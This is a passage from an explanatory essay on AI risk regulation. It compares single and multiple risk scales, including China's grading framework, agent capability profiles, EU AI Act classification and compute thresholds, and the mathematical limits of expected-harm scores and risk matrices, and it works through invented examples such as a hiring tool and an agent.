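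| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophic harm | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

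The risks have almost equal average severities but different chances of catastrophe. Averaging an ordinal scale hides this difference because it treats every step on the scale as equal. On a scale of expected harm, the chance of catastrophe would dominate the result, and false information would probably fall well behind weapons. The confidence intervals overlap too much to rank the first four reliably.

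There are good reasons to think the probabilities are too high. Some experts nominated themselves, and people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues. Specialists also tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, but one counted only events that killed at least 800 million people, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

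The financial threshold may explain part of the result. Saeri and colleagues raised it from $10 billion to $100 billion because some of the risks already cost more than $10 billion a year. Such a risk would cost over $50 billion in five years without getting worse. An expert who thought in five-year totals might reasonably assign a fair amount of probability to "catastrophic" while expecting only that a familiar problem would double.

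The survey scores kinds of risk, not systems, so it gives no grade to the hiring tool or the agent. Its category for unfair discrimination includes the hiring tool along with every other system that treats groups unequally, and its category for weapons and cyberattacks includes any model that might help with them. Dividing these figures among the systems in each category would not give a grade for each system. If criminals can choose among ten equally useful models, withdrawing one prevents almost no crime, even though all ten contribute to the risk. A scale for systems would need an estimate of how much each one changes the total harm, which the experts were not asked to give.

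### China's five levels

China is preparing a single scale for AI applications of every kind, though the scale doesn't calculate expected harm. It comes from the non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which two bodies under the country's internet regulator released in September 2025. One of them, TC260, writes many of China's technical standards for AI. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) lists the framework's three grading factors as the level of intelligence, the nature of the application and its scale, so the grade roughly combines capability, use and exposure. The five grades run from "low" to "extremely serious" in the English version in *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, SESEC's summary for European standards bodies.

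TC260's draft guide *人工智能应用安全指引 总则* (January 2026) explains how an organisation would use the grades. Before development, the organisation identifies risks from the technology itself, from how people will apply it, and from its wider effects on society. It then considers the setting and the level of intelligence and reaches an overall judgment. The guide gives no weights for these factors and does not require probabilities.

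An organisation may build or run the application only if its safety-maturity rating is at least as high as the application's grade. Otherwise, it must improve or make way for another organisation. If the setting, the level of intelligence or the number of users changes significantly, the safety tests must be repeated, and if the safeguards no longer work, the project returns to the planning stage. This rule would catch a change that the EU's use-based tiers miss, such as a small firm's hiring tool spreading to a large recruitment platform.

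The guide applies to all industries and its glossary defines agents, so it covers both the hiring tool and the agent, but it contains no graded example of either. Suppose a recruitment platform uses the hiring tool on 2 million applicants, while 500 people use the agent. The hiring tool rates higher for scale and the agent rates higher for intelligence, so an overall judgment could rank either one first. Sheehan and Singer call the grading system "relatively high-level" and note that regulators in each sector are supposed to adapt it. A level 3 from a banking regulator might therefore not match one from a health regulator.

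A separate national standard is supposed to set out the grading method. China Briefing, a business news service, reports that TC260 published a draft on 15 July 2026 and is accepting comments until 13 September 2027, an unusually long period. Digital Policy Alert, a regulation tracker, still lists the standard as in consultation (*National Standard on Security Classification and Grading Method*).

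## The case for several scales

Supporters of several scales argue that AI systems differ in ways that need different safeguards, and that a single grade loses the information needed to choose those safeguards. China's draft guide, for example, combines an application's intelligence, purpose and scale into one grade, without fixing how much each should count. Some supporters would keep such ratings separate and give each system a profile of them, some would write separate laws for different kinds of AI, and some would regulate the companies that build the most advanced AI.

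### Profiles for agents

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, rate agents from 0 to 5 on four dimensions:

- Autonomy is how far an agent can act without outside direction. The levels come from the car industry's scale for self-driving. At level 1 the agent automates a single task, at level 3 it does most tasks but needs a person for critical decisions, and at level 5 it needs nobody.
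- Efficacy is how much an agent can change its surroundings. It depends on how far-reaching the agent's actions are, and on whether they take place in a simulation, in the physical world, or in a "mediated" setting, where people have to act on the output.
- Goal complexity runs from one goal pursued directly (level 1), through many subgoals that the agent has to balance and put in order (level 4), to goals that it generates for itself (level 5).
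- Generality runs from one task (level 1), through a group of closely related tasks (level 2), to everything that people can do by thinking (level 5).

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rated the four real systems in this table. The ratings for the four invented products use the same definitions but are rougher.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
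| ChatGPT-3.5, without tools | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Hiring tool | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Protein-design model | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| General-purpose model | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Agent | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

The agent rates higher for autonomy and efficacy than the general-purpose model inside it, because the agent can use an email account and a payment card.

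Each dimension matters for a different safeguard. More autonomy calls for closer monitoring and a way to override the agent, while more efficacy calls for stronger protection against damage, especially physical damage. As goals become more complex, it gets harder to check whether the agent is pursuing them properly. An evaluator can compare a summary with one that a person wrote, but has no similarly simple check for a long-term plan. Generality affects whether rules for one sector are enough.

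Adding up the ratings would hide all of this. The agent and the Waymo car both total 14, but the car needs crash tests and the agent needs a spending limit. The total would also give every step on every dimension equal weight, which the definitions don't support.

Profiles can still rank some systems without a total score. One system is clearly more of an agent than another if it rates higher on at least one dimension and lower on none. By that test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet outranks both AlphaGo and ChatGPT-3.5, and the Waymo car outranks AlphaGo. The other three pairs of real systems can't be ranked this way.

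The four invented products do have a complete order, with the hiring tool at the bottom, then the protein-design model, the general-purpose model and the agent. But they are ordered by agency, not danger. The protein-design model is only one step above the hiring tool on two dimensions, and none of the four ratings reflects that it could propose a toxin. A fifth rating for the worst plausible misuse would fix that, but the products might well no longer have a complete order.

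The choice of dimensions is therefore a judgement too. *Decentralized Governance of Autonomous AI Agents* (2024) uses autonomy, decision-making complexity, adaptability and potential impact. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) collects attributes from 21 scholarly works, including the ability to coordinate with other agents, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel don't rate separately.

Even a single dimension can combine different kinds of factors. On the efficacy scale, an agent with almost complete control of a simulation gets a 3, and so does one with slight influence in the physical world. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel accept that these weightings may need to change and suggest that speed, scale and reversibility could also count.

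*Levels of AGI* (Morris and colleagues, 2023) placed narrow and general systems on a single grid earlier. As Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe it, the grid separates breadth from performance, which it measures against skilled adults. A "competent" system matches the median skilled adult and a "virtuoso" matches the 99th percentile. AlphaGo counted as a virtuoso narrow system, while the leading language models of the time were general but only "emerging", about level with an unskilled person. A narrow system can therefore be far better at its job than a general one, but the grid doesn't measure the harm either could do.

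### Turning a profile into a yes or no

A law that gives general-purpose models their own duties has to determine which models are general-purpose. Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, propose a way to do this for the EU's AI Act. The Joint Research Centre published their study in the same collection as Hobbhahn and colleagues' capability score, and it too is outside advice with no legal force. The evaluator would work in four steps:

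1. Define what is under test, including any tools that the model may use.
2. Exclude any model that can't take instructions for a flexible range of tasks.
3. Score the remaining models in four areas: attention and search, comprehension and expression, learning and abstraction, and quantitative and logical reasoning.
4. Combine the scores and compare the result with a cut-off.

The scores come from more than 16,000 questions, each rated by a language model for how heavily it draws on each ability. The tested model's score for an ability is the difficulty level at which it gets half the questions right. For each ability, the evaluator leaves out questions that are harder in some other respect, so that weak arithmetic, for example, doesn't lower the score for comprehension. Burden and colleagues would also like to calibrate the levels against people, so that roughly one person in 1,000 could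 answer a level 3 question. That would be expensive at the highest levels, where even one correct answer might require 100,000 participants.

With an ordinary average, eight of 15 models counted as general-purpose at a cut-off of 3.5, four at 4.0 and one at 4.5. The geometric and harmonic means, which penalise a model more for one weak area, gave the same counts at all three cut-offs. The choice of cut-off therefore mattered much more than the choice of formula.

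Burden and colleagues leave that choice to the authorities and suggest publishing it with the reasons. They say that 4.0 seems to pick out the models that experts would consider general-purpose, and give GPT-4o as an example. But GPT-4o averages 3.90 in their own results, just below 4.0.

The method would exclude the hiring tool at the second step, before any testing, and probably the protein-design model too. It sorts models into tracks but doesn't measure how dangerous they are. Four scores may describe a model better than one, but someone still has to reduce them to a yes-or-no decision before a legal duty can apply.

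### Separate legal tracks

Koonin (2026), of the Hoover Institution, argues that calls for AI regulation confuse the use of AI systems within a country with the development of more capable ones at the global frontier. Koonin considers regulating use broadly feasible, but thinks traditional methods work less well on development, partly because compliance is so hard to verify. The EU already has separate tracks for systems and models, but few other governments distinguish them so clearly.

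*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) surveys rules on general-purpose AI in 20 jurisdictions that have no frontier developer, including the EU, Brazil, India, Japan, Kenya and South Korea. Five researchers searched the original texts of laws, guidance, strategies and bills up to 30 July 2026 for duties in four areas: assessing large-scale risks, testing models, prohibitions and their monitoring, and reporting serious incidents. When a completed search found nothing, they recorded the absence as a finding. Outside experts then checked the results for each jurisdiction.

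Of 101 relevant documents, 42 defined general-purpose AI or something close to it. Most of the definitions describe what a model produces, such as text or images, rather than what it can do. Singapore's framework, for example, covers a small tool that generates content but not a highly general model that generates none. Just over two-thirds of the 52 definitions don't mention the ability to perform a variety of tasks, which is what separates a general-purpose model from a narrow tool. "Generative AI" is the defined term in 27 of the definitions and "general-purpose AI" in only eight.

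(Part of this pattern could come from the method, since Schwab and colleagues accepted definitions of generative AI as relevant. Their main findings held when they left out the 12 documents that qualified only on that basis.)

Most of the prohibitions also concern uses. Of the 127 that Schwab and colleagues found, 90 ban or limit a use, 24 a capability and 13 an outcome. Only the EU and South Korea make any duty depend on a measured property of the model itself.

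The EU and South Korea don't agree on which models to cover. The EU presumes systemic risk from 10^25 training operations. South Korea has a 2025 Framework Act, and its 2026 decree sets the line at 10^26. To fall in South Korea's class, a model must also be state of the art and pass a severity test. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations would therefore normally have systemic-risk duties in the EU but fall outside the South Korean class, however capable it was. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations, so they would also fall outside the South Korean class if South Korea counts compute as Anthropic does.

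"Has a separate track for dangerous models" describes two quite different policies in these laws, though a company can comply with both.

### Regulating the developer

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose that the United States regulate companies instead of sorting models. Special duties would apply to any company that spends more than a set amount on developing advanced general AI. Their illustrative threshold is $1 billion spent in the previous calendar year or planned for the current one. They don't specify the duties, which could range from publishing information about risks to inspections like those at nuclear plants.

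They object to compute thresholds partly because compute has become a poor guide to ability. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024, almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, yet it could beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding. Compute is also hard to define. If a company uses one model to write training text for another, or restarts a failed training run, it is unclear how much of that compute should count. A threshold based directly on dangerous abilities would have a worse flaw, because it would give companies a reason not to look for those abilities.

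Use-based rules can also err by covering too much. Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss a Texas bill, HB 1709, that would have required impact assessments for AI that materially affects access to jobs, among other things. A business that advertised a job on social media might have had to assess the site's algorithm, because it affects who sees the advertisement.

Supporters' main argument for several scales is that some dangers involve the whole company rather than a single model. A spy could steal a valuable algorithm, or an employee could sabotage the safety systems. Two models could also be more dangerous together than apart, if one is a skilled agent with no useful knowledge of biological weapons and the other is a weaker model that has that knowledge. A rule about either model alone would not cover the combined danger.

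Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks, where a failure in the firm's processes can suddenly make a safe product risky. A drug rarely changes like that after it leaves the factory, so drug regulators can approve one product at a time. If the duty falls on the company rather than on each model, nobody has to decide whether an updated model is legally a new one. The company could report regularly on all its models.

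One objection is that a developer might escape coverage by splitting its spending among several companies to stay below the limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have ways to treat connected companies as one, and that there are so few frontier developers that such a trick would be obvious. Another objection is that dangerous abilities may spread to models well behind the frontier, whose developers spend far less. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the leading companies would still need special rules, but admit they have no very good answer for everyone else.

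Lawfare describes a related idea, a self-regulatory body whose rules would legally bind all frontier developers. Like Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal, it would put the whole frontier industry under one regime without grading each model.

Neither idea covers the whole range from narrow tools to agents. Ball and Ramakrishnan explicitly exclude narrow tools, so the hiring tool would need another law. An agent from a frontier developer would be covered through its maker, but an agent that a small company builds on the same model would not.

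### Gaps and choices at the boundaries

Separate tracks work well for a system that clearly belongs on one, but the protein-design model could fall outside all of them. Drug research isn't on the EU's list of high-risk uses, a model that outputs only proteins probably isn't general-purpose by Burden and colleagues' method, and its developer might spend $20 million a year, far below Ball and Ramakrishnan's limit. A government could add a track for biology, but it would then have to decide which biological models belong there.

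Incident reporting has similar gaps. South Korea's AI law has no channel for reporting serious incidents. Schwab and colleagues found the only such provision in voluntary guidelines for financial companies, although a draft notice might change this. The guidelines would ask a bank to tell its supervisor if the agent drained customers' accounts, but they wouldn't apply to a clinic if the agent deleted patients' records.

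Several countries rely on older reporting systems for fraud, cyberattacks or data breaches, so an AI failure that fits none of these categories may not have to be reported to anyone. Schwab and colleagues also found no body in any of the 20 jurisdictions with the job of combining reports from different companies. A fault that causes minor problems under every system could stay below the reporting threshold of each.

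Boundaries also let providers influence which rules they face. A developer could keep a training run just below a compute threshold, or argue for a way of counting compute that puts the run below it. It could also sell a general-purpose model only inside a single-purpose product. Burden and colleagues mention that technical measures, perhaps cryptographic ones, might lock a model to one application or device. Lighter duties may be reasonable if the lock holds, because fewer people can misuse the model. But if customers can remove the lock, the provider gets easier rules without a matching reduction in risk.

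A product can also change tracks after release. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel ask when one agent becomes a different agent, since new tools, memory or more users can alter its profile even if the underlying model stays the same. They favour regularly reassessing each deployment, which would catch such changes but take much more work than classifying a product once.

### One budget for all the tracks

Regulators still have to compare risks across separate scales. A government with 40 inspectors has to decide how many will examine hiring tools and how many will examine general-purpose models. Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves rank across tracks when they argue, perhaps rightly, that a high spending limit would direct scarce regulatory resources to where they are needed most.

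Suppose one more inspector could either prevent 200 wrongful rejections a year by checking hiring tools, or reduce the yearly chance of a serious AI accident by 0.1 percentage points by checking general-purpose models. Sending the inspector to the models does more good only if the accident would be worse than 200,000 wrongful rejections (200 ÷ 0.001). The government has to decide where to send the inspector even though it may never mention that figure, and some people would say the two harms cannot be measured against each other.

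Supporters of several scales can reply that an openly stated judgement is better than a misleading total score. The government could announce that it is sending the inspector to the models because an accident there might be irreversible, and that it accepts that hiring tools will unfairly reject more applicants as a result. Applicants, companies and members of parliament could dispute that reasoning. If the government announced only that models scored 12 and hiring tools scored 5, the same judgement would be hidden in the weights behind the scores, and the decision would look like a measurement.

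This is a good argument against a total that nobody can justify, but a weaker defence of never calculating anything. Suppose that a year later the same government kept an inspector working on hiring tools to prevent 50 wrongful rejections, when the inspector could again have reduced the chance of an accident by 0.1 percentage points. That decision makes sense only if the accident is no worse than 50,000 rejections, which contradicts the previous year's choice. The government could publish sensible reasons for both decisions, and nobody would notice the conflict without doing the division.

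## Whether different harms can share a unit

A government that divides its inspectors between hiring tools and general-purpose models has to weigh wrongful rejections of job applicants against a small chance of mass death. A single scale would extend that comparison to every pair of systems, which is possible only if harms this different have something measurable in common.

The AI Act seems to assume that different harms can share a unit, because it defines risk in the usual way, as probability combined with severity, which sounds like multiplication. But the Act protects health, safety and fundamental rights, and no official document explains how to calculate a risk to all three. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) shows that "probability", "severity" and "combination" can each mean several things, and that the choice of meaning can change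 which systems count as high-risk.

### A calculation with invented numbers

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a recruitment platform's hiring tool wrongly rejects 20,000 people a year, each with a severity of 1. Suppose also that a general-purpose model has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of causing a disaster with a severity of one billion. A disaster that killed a million people would have that severity if each death counted as much as 1,000 wrongful rejections.

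The most straightforward way to combine probability and severity is the expected-harm sum from probabilistic risk assessment, which Gasiola and colleagues call expected risk. The hiring tool scores 20,000 × 1 = 20,000. The model scores 1/100,000 × 1,000,000,000 = 10,000, so the hiring tool is twice as risky. That result is easy to reverse:

| Assumption changed | Hiring tool | General-purpose model | Which ranks higher |
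|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20,000 | 10,000 | Hiring tool |
| The yearly chance of disaster is 1 in 10,000 | 20,000 | 100,000 | Model |
| A wrongful rejection counts as 0.1 | 2,000 | 10,000 | Model |
| The regulator judges severity first, with a cut-off of one million | Below the cut-off | Above the cut-off | Model |

The two scores are equal when the chance of disaster is 1 in 50,000, only twice the original guess. Nobody can estimate the probability of an unprecedented event to within a factor of two. Better evidence might narrow the estimate, but it wouldn't determine whether a lost job counts as 1 or 0.1, or whether severity should come first.

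### Which event the probability refers to

Gasiola and colleagues explain the first ambiguity with a weather forecast. A 40% chance of rain could mean that it rained at some point on 40% of similar past days. It could also mean that each minute of the day has a 40% chance of rain, in which case some rain during the day is almost certain.

The hiring tool has the same ambiguity. If the platform handles 2 million applications a year, a tool with a 1% chance of wrongly rejecting a particular applicant is practically certain to wrongly reject somebody during the year. If people use the model a billion times a day, a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000 is less than 1 in 36 quadrillion per use, and at that volume almost any risk looks safe when stated per use.

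Expected risk stays the same however the event is defined, provided the assessor multiplies by the number of uses. For the hiring tool, 2,000,000 × 1% × 1 is still 20,000. But a rule that ignores harms below some probability gives different answers for different definitions of the event. Mixing the definitions is even worse. The hiring tool's risk per applicant is 0.01 and the model's risk per year is 10,000, so comparing them would make the model seem a million times as risky.

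An assessor who estimates probabilities only from past frequencies would give an event that has never happened a probability of zero. A Bayesian assessor, who starts from a prior estimate and updates it, would give it a probability above zero. A cautious assessor might use the highest probability that is reasonably consistent with the data. After three years without a disaster, that would be about 63% per year, the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval. The model's score could therefore be zero or about 630 million on the same three-year record.

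Gasiola and colleagues recommend requiring estimates under several interpretations. Here the range of estimates would be too wide to rank the model, but it would at least stop anyone from presenting three years without incident as evidence of safety.

### What one unit of severity is

Money is the usual unit for comparing unlike harms. It works fairly well for damage to property or a business, though a house can be worth more to its owner than to a buyer. Privacy is harder to price, because a person whose data leaks may lose no money but still worry about future misuse and behave differently as a result. Freedom of expression and the rule of law are harder still to price. In its impact assessment for the AI Act, the Commission stated that it could not quantify effects on fundamental rights, at least not in money.

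Courts put prices on some rights when they award damages. In one case that Gasiola and colleagues cite, an EU court ordered the Commission to pay €400 to a person whose data it had unlawfully transferred outside the EU. If a million people had the same claim, the total would be €400 million. But the court was deciding what to pay one person, not how much society should spend to prevent such transfers, so the total doesn't show that the transfers would be as bad as a €400 million factory fire.

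Lost wages could put a price on part of the harm when a hiring tool wrongly rejects someone. Suppose the tool rejects two equally qualified people, one because of a random error and the other because of her ethnicity, and each loses €5,000 in wages. The harms are equal in euros, but anti-discrimination law treats the second as a separate wrong, and pricing that wrong would require a measure other than lost wages.

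Engineers sometimes avoid the problem by ranking unlike harms on one scale. Failure mode and effects analysis, a common method for finding faults in products, rates severity from 1 to 10. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* points out that the lower ranks cover annoyances and the top ranks cover safety failures, and that users multiply the rank by their ratings for other factors. A frequent annoyance (severity 2, frequency 9) can then get the same score as a rare safety failure (severity 9, frequency 2). Multiplying the ranks treats the safety failure as four and a half times as bad as the annoyance, which ordinal ranks can't justify because they give only the order of severity.

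### Multiplying, or judging severity first

Expected risk can give an extreme harm a tiny score if its probability is low enough, which Gasiola and colleagues call a blind spot. If the chance of the invented disaster were 1 in 100 million a year, the model would score 10, the same as ten wrongful rejections. Many people would want a regulator to scrutinize the model more closely than a score of 10 would justify.

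A severity-first regulator judges severity first and estimates probability only for systems above a cut-off. This saves work, since probabilities take a lot of work to estimate. A probability-first regulator does the reverse. The two could have the same information and still pick different systems. A severity cut-off of one million would leave only the general-purpose model for further attention, while a probability cut-off of 1% a year would leave only the hiring tool.

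Gasiola and colleagues argue that the AI Act implies a severity-first approach. With some exceptions, the Act bans the police from identifying people in public places by live facial recognition and similar methods, however rarely this would do harm. Such bans would be hard to explain if the Act regulated purely by expected risk. They read the list of high-risk uses as starting from severity too, because it contains only uses with severe effects. Probability comes in later, when a provider may argue that its particular system poses no significant risk.

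This is a plausible reading of the law, but it doesn't necessarily put disasters ahead of unfair rejections. Hiring is on the high-risk list, so lawmakers have already decided that its harms are severe enough. In the invented example, both systems would exceed a cut-off of 0.5, and the regulator would again have to compare probabilities. The definition of the event also matters, because with a cut-off of 10,000, the hiring tool falls below the line if the event is one rejection and above it if the event is a year of rejections.

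The Act's classes also depend on more than risk. The Act bans AI that infers workers' emotions but allows it for medical or safety reasons, even though the intrusion on the worker may be the same. Gasiola and colleagues conclude that the Act balances expected harm against the benefits of a system's purpose and the costs of regulating it. If so, two systems with equal risk can belong in different tiers, so even a perfect unit of harm wouldn't reproduce the Act's classification.

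(More factors would mean more choices. Parliament's negotiating text, which Digital Policy Alert reproduces, defined a "significant risk" by its severity, intensity, probability and duration and by whom it could affect. It gave no weights.)

### Risk hacking

This leaves room for what Gasiola and colleagues call "risk hacking", in which a company chooses the interpretation that gives its product a low rating. The hiring tool's developer could do this without making a false statement. It could report a 1% error rate per applicant instead of 20,000 errors a year. It could argue that most rejected applicants soon find other work, so each error should count as 0.1. It could also decide not to investigate what happened to the people it rejected, because the past-frequency method gives unrecorded harm an estimated probability of zero.

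The AI Act blocks one such route with a rule that doesn't require a risk estimate. Under *Article 6*, as officially published online by the European Commission, a system on the high-risk list always counts as high-risk if it profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate them automatically, for instance to predict their performance at work. The hiring tool almost certainly does this, so its developer can't avoid the high-risk class by arguing that mistakes are rare. The developer would still estimate the tool's risks when deciding which safeguards it needs, and could choose a convenient method for that estimate.

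A single numerical scale would be easier for companies to manipulate than a list of uses. A company can hardly deny that recruitment software is for recruitment, but it can dispute small differences in a risk score. A regulator could reduce this problem by requiring everyone to measure the same event, use the same unit and combine the results in the same way, though people could still disagree with the values the regulator chose.

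### Risk matrices

Many organisations use a risk matrix, the grid of frequency and severity ratings described earlier, to avoid estimating exact numbers. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) found mathematically that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%. It can give very different risks the same rating or, as with the two fuel leaks, rate a smaller risk above a larger one. If severe hazards tend to be rare and mild ones common, a matrix can be "worse than useless", meaning that choosing at random would give better results.

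Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, explain the last result with a grid of only four cells. A hazard with low frequency and low severity rates "low", one with high frequency and high severity rates "high", and the other two combinations rate "medium". Suppose that frequency and severity each run from 0 to 1, that "high" starts at 0.5, and that frequency always equals 0.75 minus severity. Then:

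- A hazard with a severity of 0.375 and a frequency of 0.375 rates "low". Its risk, the product of the two, is about 0.14.
- A hazard with a severity of 0.7 and a frequency of 0.05 rates "medium". Its risk is 0.035, a quarter as much.

With these numbers, the matrix ranks every such pair wrongly, because every "medium" hazard carries less risk than every "low" one. The hiring tool and the general-purpose model fit the same pattern, with frequent mild harm from the tool and rare severe harm from the model. The pattern is common because people work hardest to prevent the worst accidents.

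Real hazards may fit the matrix better. Vatanpour and colleagues tested it on 12 infections that blood transfusions can pass on, using Canadian data from 1987 to 1996. Frequency and severity had a strong negative correlation (−0.81), as Cox's worst case requires, yet every infection the matrix rated "medium" posed a greater risk than every infection it rated "low". However, the "low" category included risks that differed by a factor of 1,000. They found a reversal only after adding invented hazards from a curve they had fitted to the data. They concluded that the problem was real but limited in this case, and that a matrix should inform decisions without dictating them.

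However, the test depended on a common unit of severity. Vatanpour and colleagues assigned HIV a severity of 100,000 and the mildest infections a severity of 10, then used those figures to check the matrix. This is reasonable for infections, which doctors can compare by death, disability and treatment. Cox's demonstration of an error also needs a true ranking to check the matrix against. Nobody can prove that a matrix has misranked the hiring tool and the model without first deciding how many wrongful rejections equal a death. An international standard quoted in the same study lists the difficulty of comparing risks with different kinds of consequences among the method's limitations.

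Some errors don't depend on any such decision. JPT's *Risk management*, a petroleum-industry magazine article, reports that most of the papers examined coloured their matrices inconsistently, so that some cells marked red for "unacceptable" were less risky than some marked yellow.

### No common unit, or no comparison

The lack of a unit doesn't by itself prevent a ranking, as the scale of mineral hardness showed. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, therefore uses "incommensurable" only for values without a common unit. Chang calls two things "incomparable" if no positive relation holds between them, such as one being better than the other or the two being equally good.

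Chang adds that things can only be compared in some particular respect. One stick can be longer and lighter than another, but it can't simply be "greater". The hiring tool may pose a greater risk of unfair treatment than the model but a smaller threat to life. To call either one riskier overall, a regulator has to say what matters and how much. The AI Act lists health, safety and fundamental rights but doesn't weight them.

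Even then, some pairs may resist ranking. The philosopher Joseph Raz imagined a person choosing between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Neither seems better. If they were exactly equal, a slightly higher salary for the lawyer would make the legal career better, but it doesn't seem to. The careers are therefore neither better, worse nor equal, according to this argument, which Chang calls the small improvement argument. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* uses "incommensurable" for this stronger failure, as Raz did, so the same word can mean different things in different books.)

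Suppose an official can't say whether the hiring tool's 20,000 wrongful rejections are worse than the model's small chance of disaster. If the two were exactly equal, one more rejection would make the hiring tool worse, but most officials would probably be just as unsure about 20,001 rejections.

Philosophers disagree about what this uncertainty shows:

- The official may simply not know enough. The two risks have a definite order, and more information or thought could reveal it.
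- "Worse than" may be vague, like "bald". Some cases are clear, but there is no exact number of rejections at which the hiring tool becomes worse.
- The two risks may be "on a par", a fourth relation that Chang proposes for things that are comparable without being better, worse or equal.
- They may be incomparable, so that no relation of this kind holds between them.

Only the first of these views fits a scale that gives each system one exact number, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. The others would suit a scale that gives each system a range and leaves overlapping ranges unranked. Such a scale is still useful because the disputed comparisons are between risks of similar size. Almost everyone would readily agree, for example, that a 1% chance of a million deaths is worse than ten wrongful rejections.

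Chang argues that such clear cases can be extended. Mozart is clearly more creative than a bad sculptor. If the sculptor improves in small steps until he is as good as Michelangelo, no single step seems big enough to make the two artists incomparable. By the same reasoning, if ten wrongful rejections can be compared with a disaster, a larger number should be comparable with it too. Critics dispute the argument, and even if it succeeds, it shows only that the risks can be compared, not which is worse.

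Another view is that life always outranks fair treatment, so no number of rejections could outweigh one death. Philosophers call this trumping. It would make ranking easy, but if it also applied to small chances of death, the strange result would be that a regulator sends every inspector to the general-purpose models and none to the hiring tools. Chang doubts that values rank so simply. A doctor who could save lives for 20 hours a day may reasonably stop after 16 and have a good dinner, without believing that dinner is worth more than a life. A weaker version, in which life outranks fair treatment only above some threshold, is easier to defend, but someone has to set the threshold.

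### Whether an ordering is enough

Supporters of a single scale can reply that tiers need only an ordering, and that public bodies already order unlike harms. Gasiola and colleagues point out that a court does this whenever it decides that one right outweighs another, such as data protection over a company's freedom to do business. Over many cases, these decisions could reveal how much weight each right carries. Lawmakers ordered harms in a similar way when they chose the high-risk uses. The Commission may add a use to the list only if its risk is "equivalent to, or greater than" that of the systems already there, a test it could not apply if unlike harms couldn't be compared at all.

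The reply is right about severity, but risk also includes probability, and a ranking by severity and a ranking by probability don't always determine a ranking by risk. In the invented calculation, the hiring tool's harm is more probable and the model's is more severe, whether the yearly chance of disaster is 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 10,000. But the hiring tool has the higher expected risk at 1 in 100,000, and the model has it at 1 in 10,000, so no method that uses only the two rankings can get both cases right.

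An ordering works when one system ranks higher in both severity and probability. It also works for severity-first tiers, where the regulator asks whether a harm is at least as severe as a reference harm, and then whether it is at least as probable as a reference event, without multiplying the two. This may be the best argument for reading the AI Act as Gasiola and colleagues do. However, all the systems that pass both tests land in the same tier, so the regulator can't tell which to inspect first.

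The existing orderings also give less guidance than the reply suggests. A court may correctly put data protection above business freedom on one set of facts and below it on another. Judges mostly deal with harm that has happened or with the known effects of a law, so their decisions are little help in weighing a 1 in 100,000 chance of harm. The Commission's test is easy to apply to a new use that resembles a listed one. Software that chooses tenants, for example, can be compared with software that chooses employees, but the protein-design model is unlike anything on the list.

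The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the EU's code for general-purpose models, keeps different harms separate at first, with its own tiers for each systemic risk. But a company must also decide whether the model's "overall systemic risk" is acceptable and explain how it used the tiers to decide. The code leaves the company to judge whether a model just below the limit for every risk is acceptable overall.

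A complete ordering would supply the missing unit if it ranked chances of harm as well as harms. The choice of where to send one inspector limited how bad an accident could be relative to a rejection, and enough such choices would fix the ratio. But this works only if lawmakers can make every such choice consistently. If Raz is right, some of the choices have no exact answer.

A regulator that has to divide its inspectors before philosophers agree could adopt a unit anyway. Chang notes that Aristotle thought some values too different to share a true measure but allowed that money might serve for practical purposes. The regulator could announce that a death counts as 1,000 wrongful rejections, then check how the scores change at 100 and at 10,000. In the invented example, the model would score 1,000 at the lower ratio and 100,000 at the higher one, against 20,000 for the hiring tool. The choice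 of ratio would therefore decide which system ranks higher, and the regulator would have to defend that choice in public.

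## How to score a system whose uses are unknown

A regulator can't score a general-purpose assistant without knowing or assuming what people do with it, even if it has decided how many wrongful rejections count as much as one death. An assistant here means a chat product or agent that a company builds on a general-purpose model and sells for almost any task. Its provider can study users' requests only after release, but the AI Act's high-risk duties begin before the first sale.

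### Five rules for one assistant

Take an invented assistant and 1,000 of the requests that people send it. Of these, 900 are harmless and score 1 each. Another 99 ask for help in deciding whom to hire and score 10 each. The last comes from somebody planning a serious crime and scores 1,000. The provider advertises the assistant for writing and answering questions. A regulator could score it in at least five ways:

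| Rule | Score | Who has to know what | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared purpose | 1 | The provider: what it is selling the assistant for | Before release |
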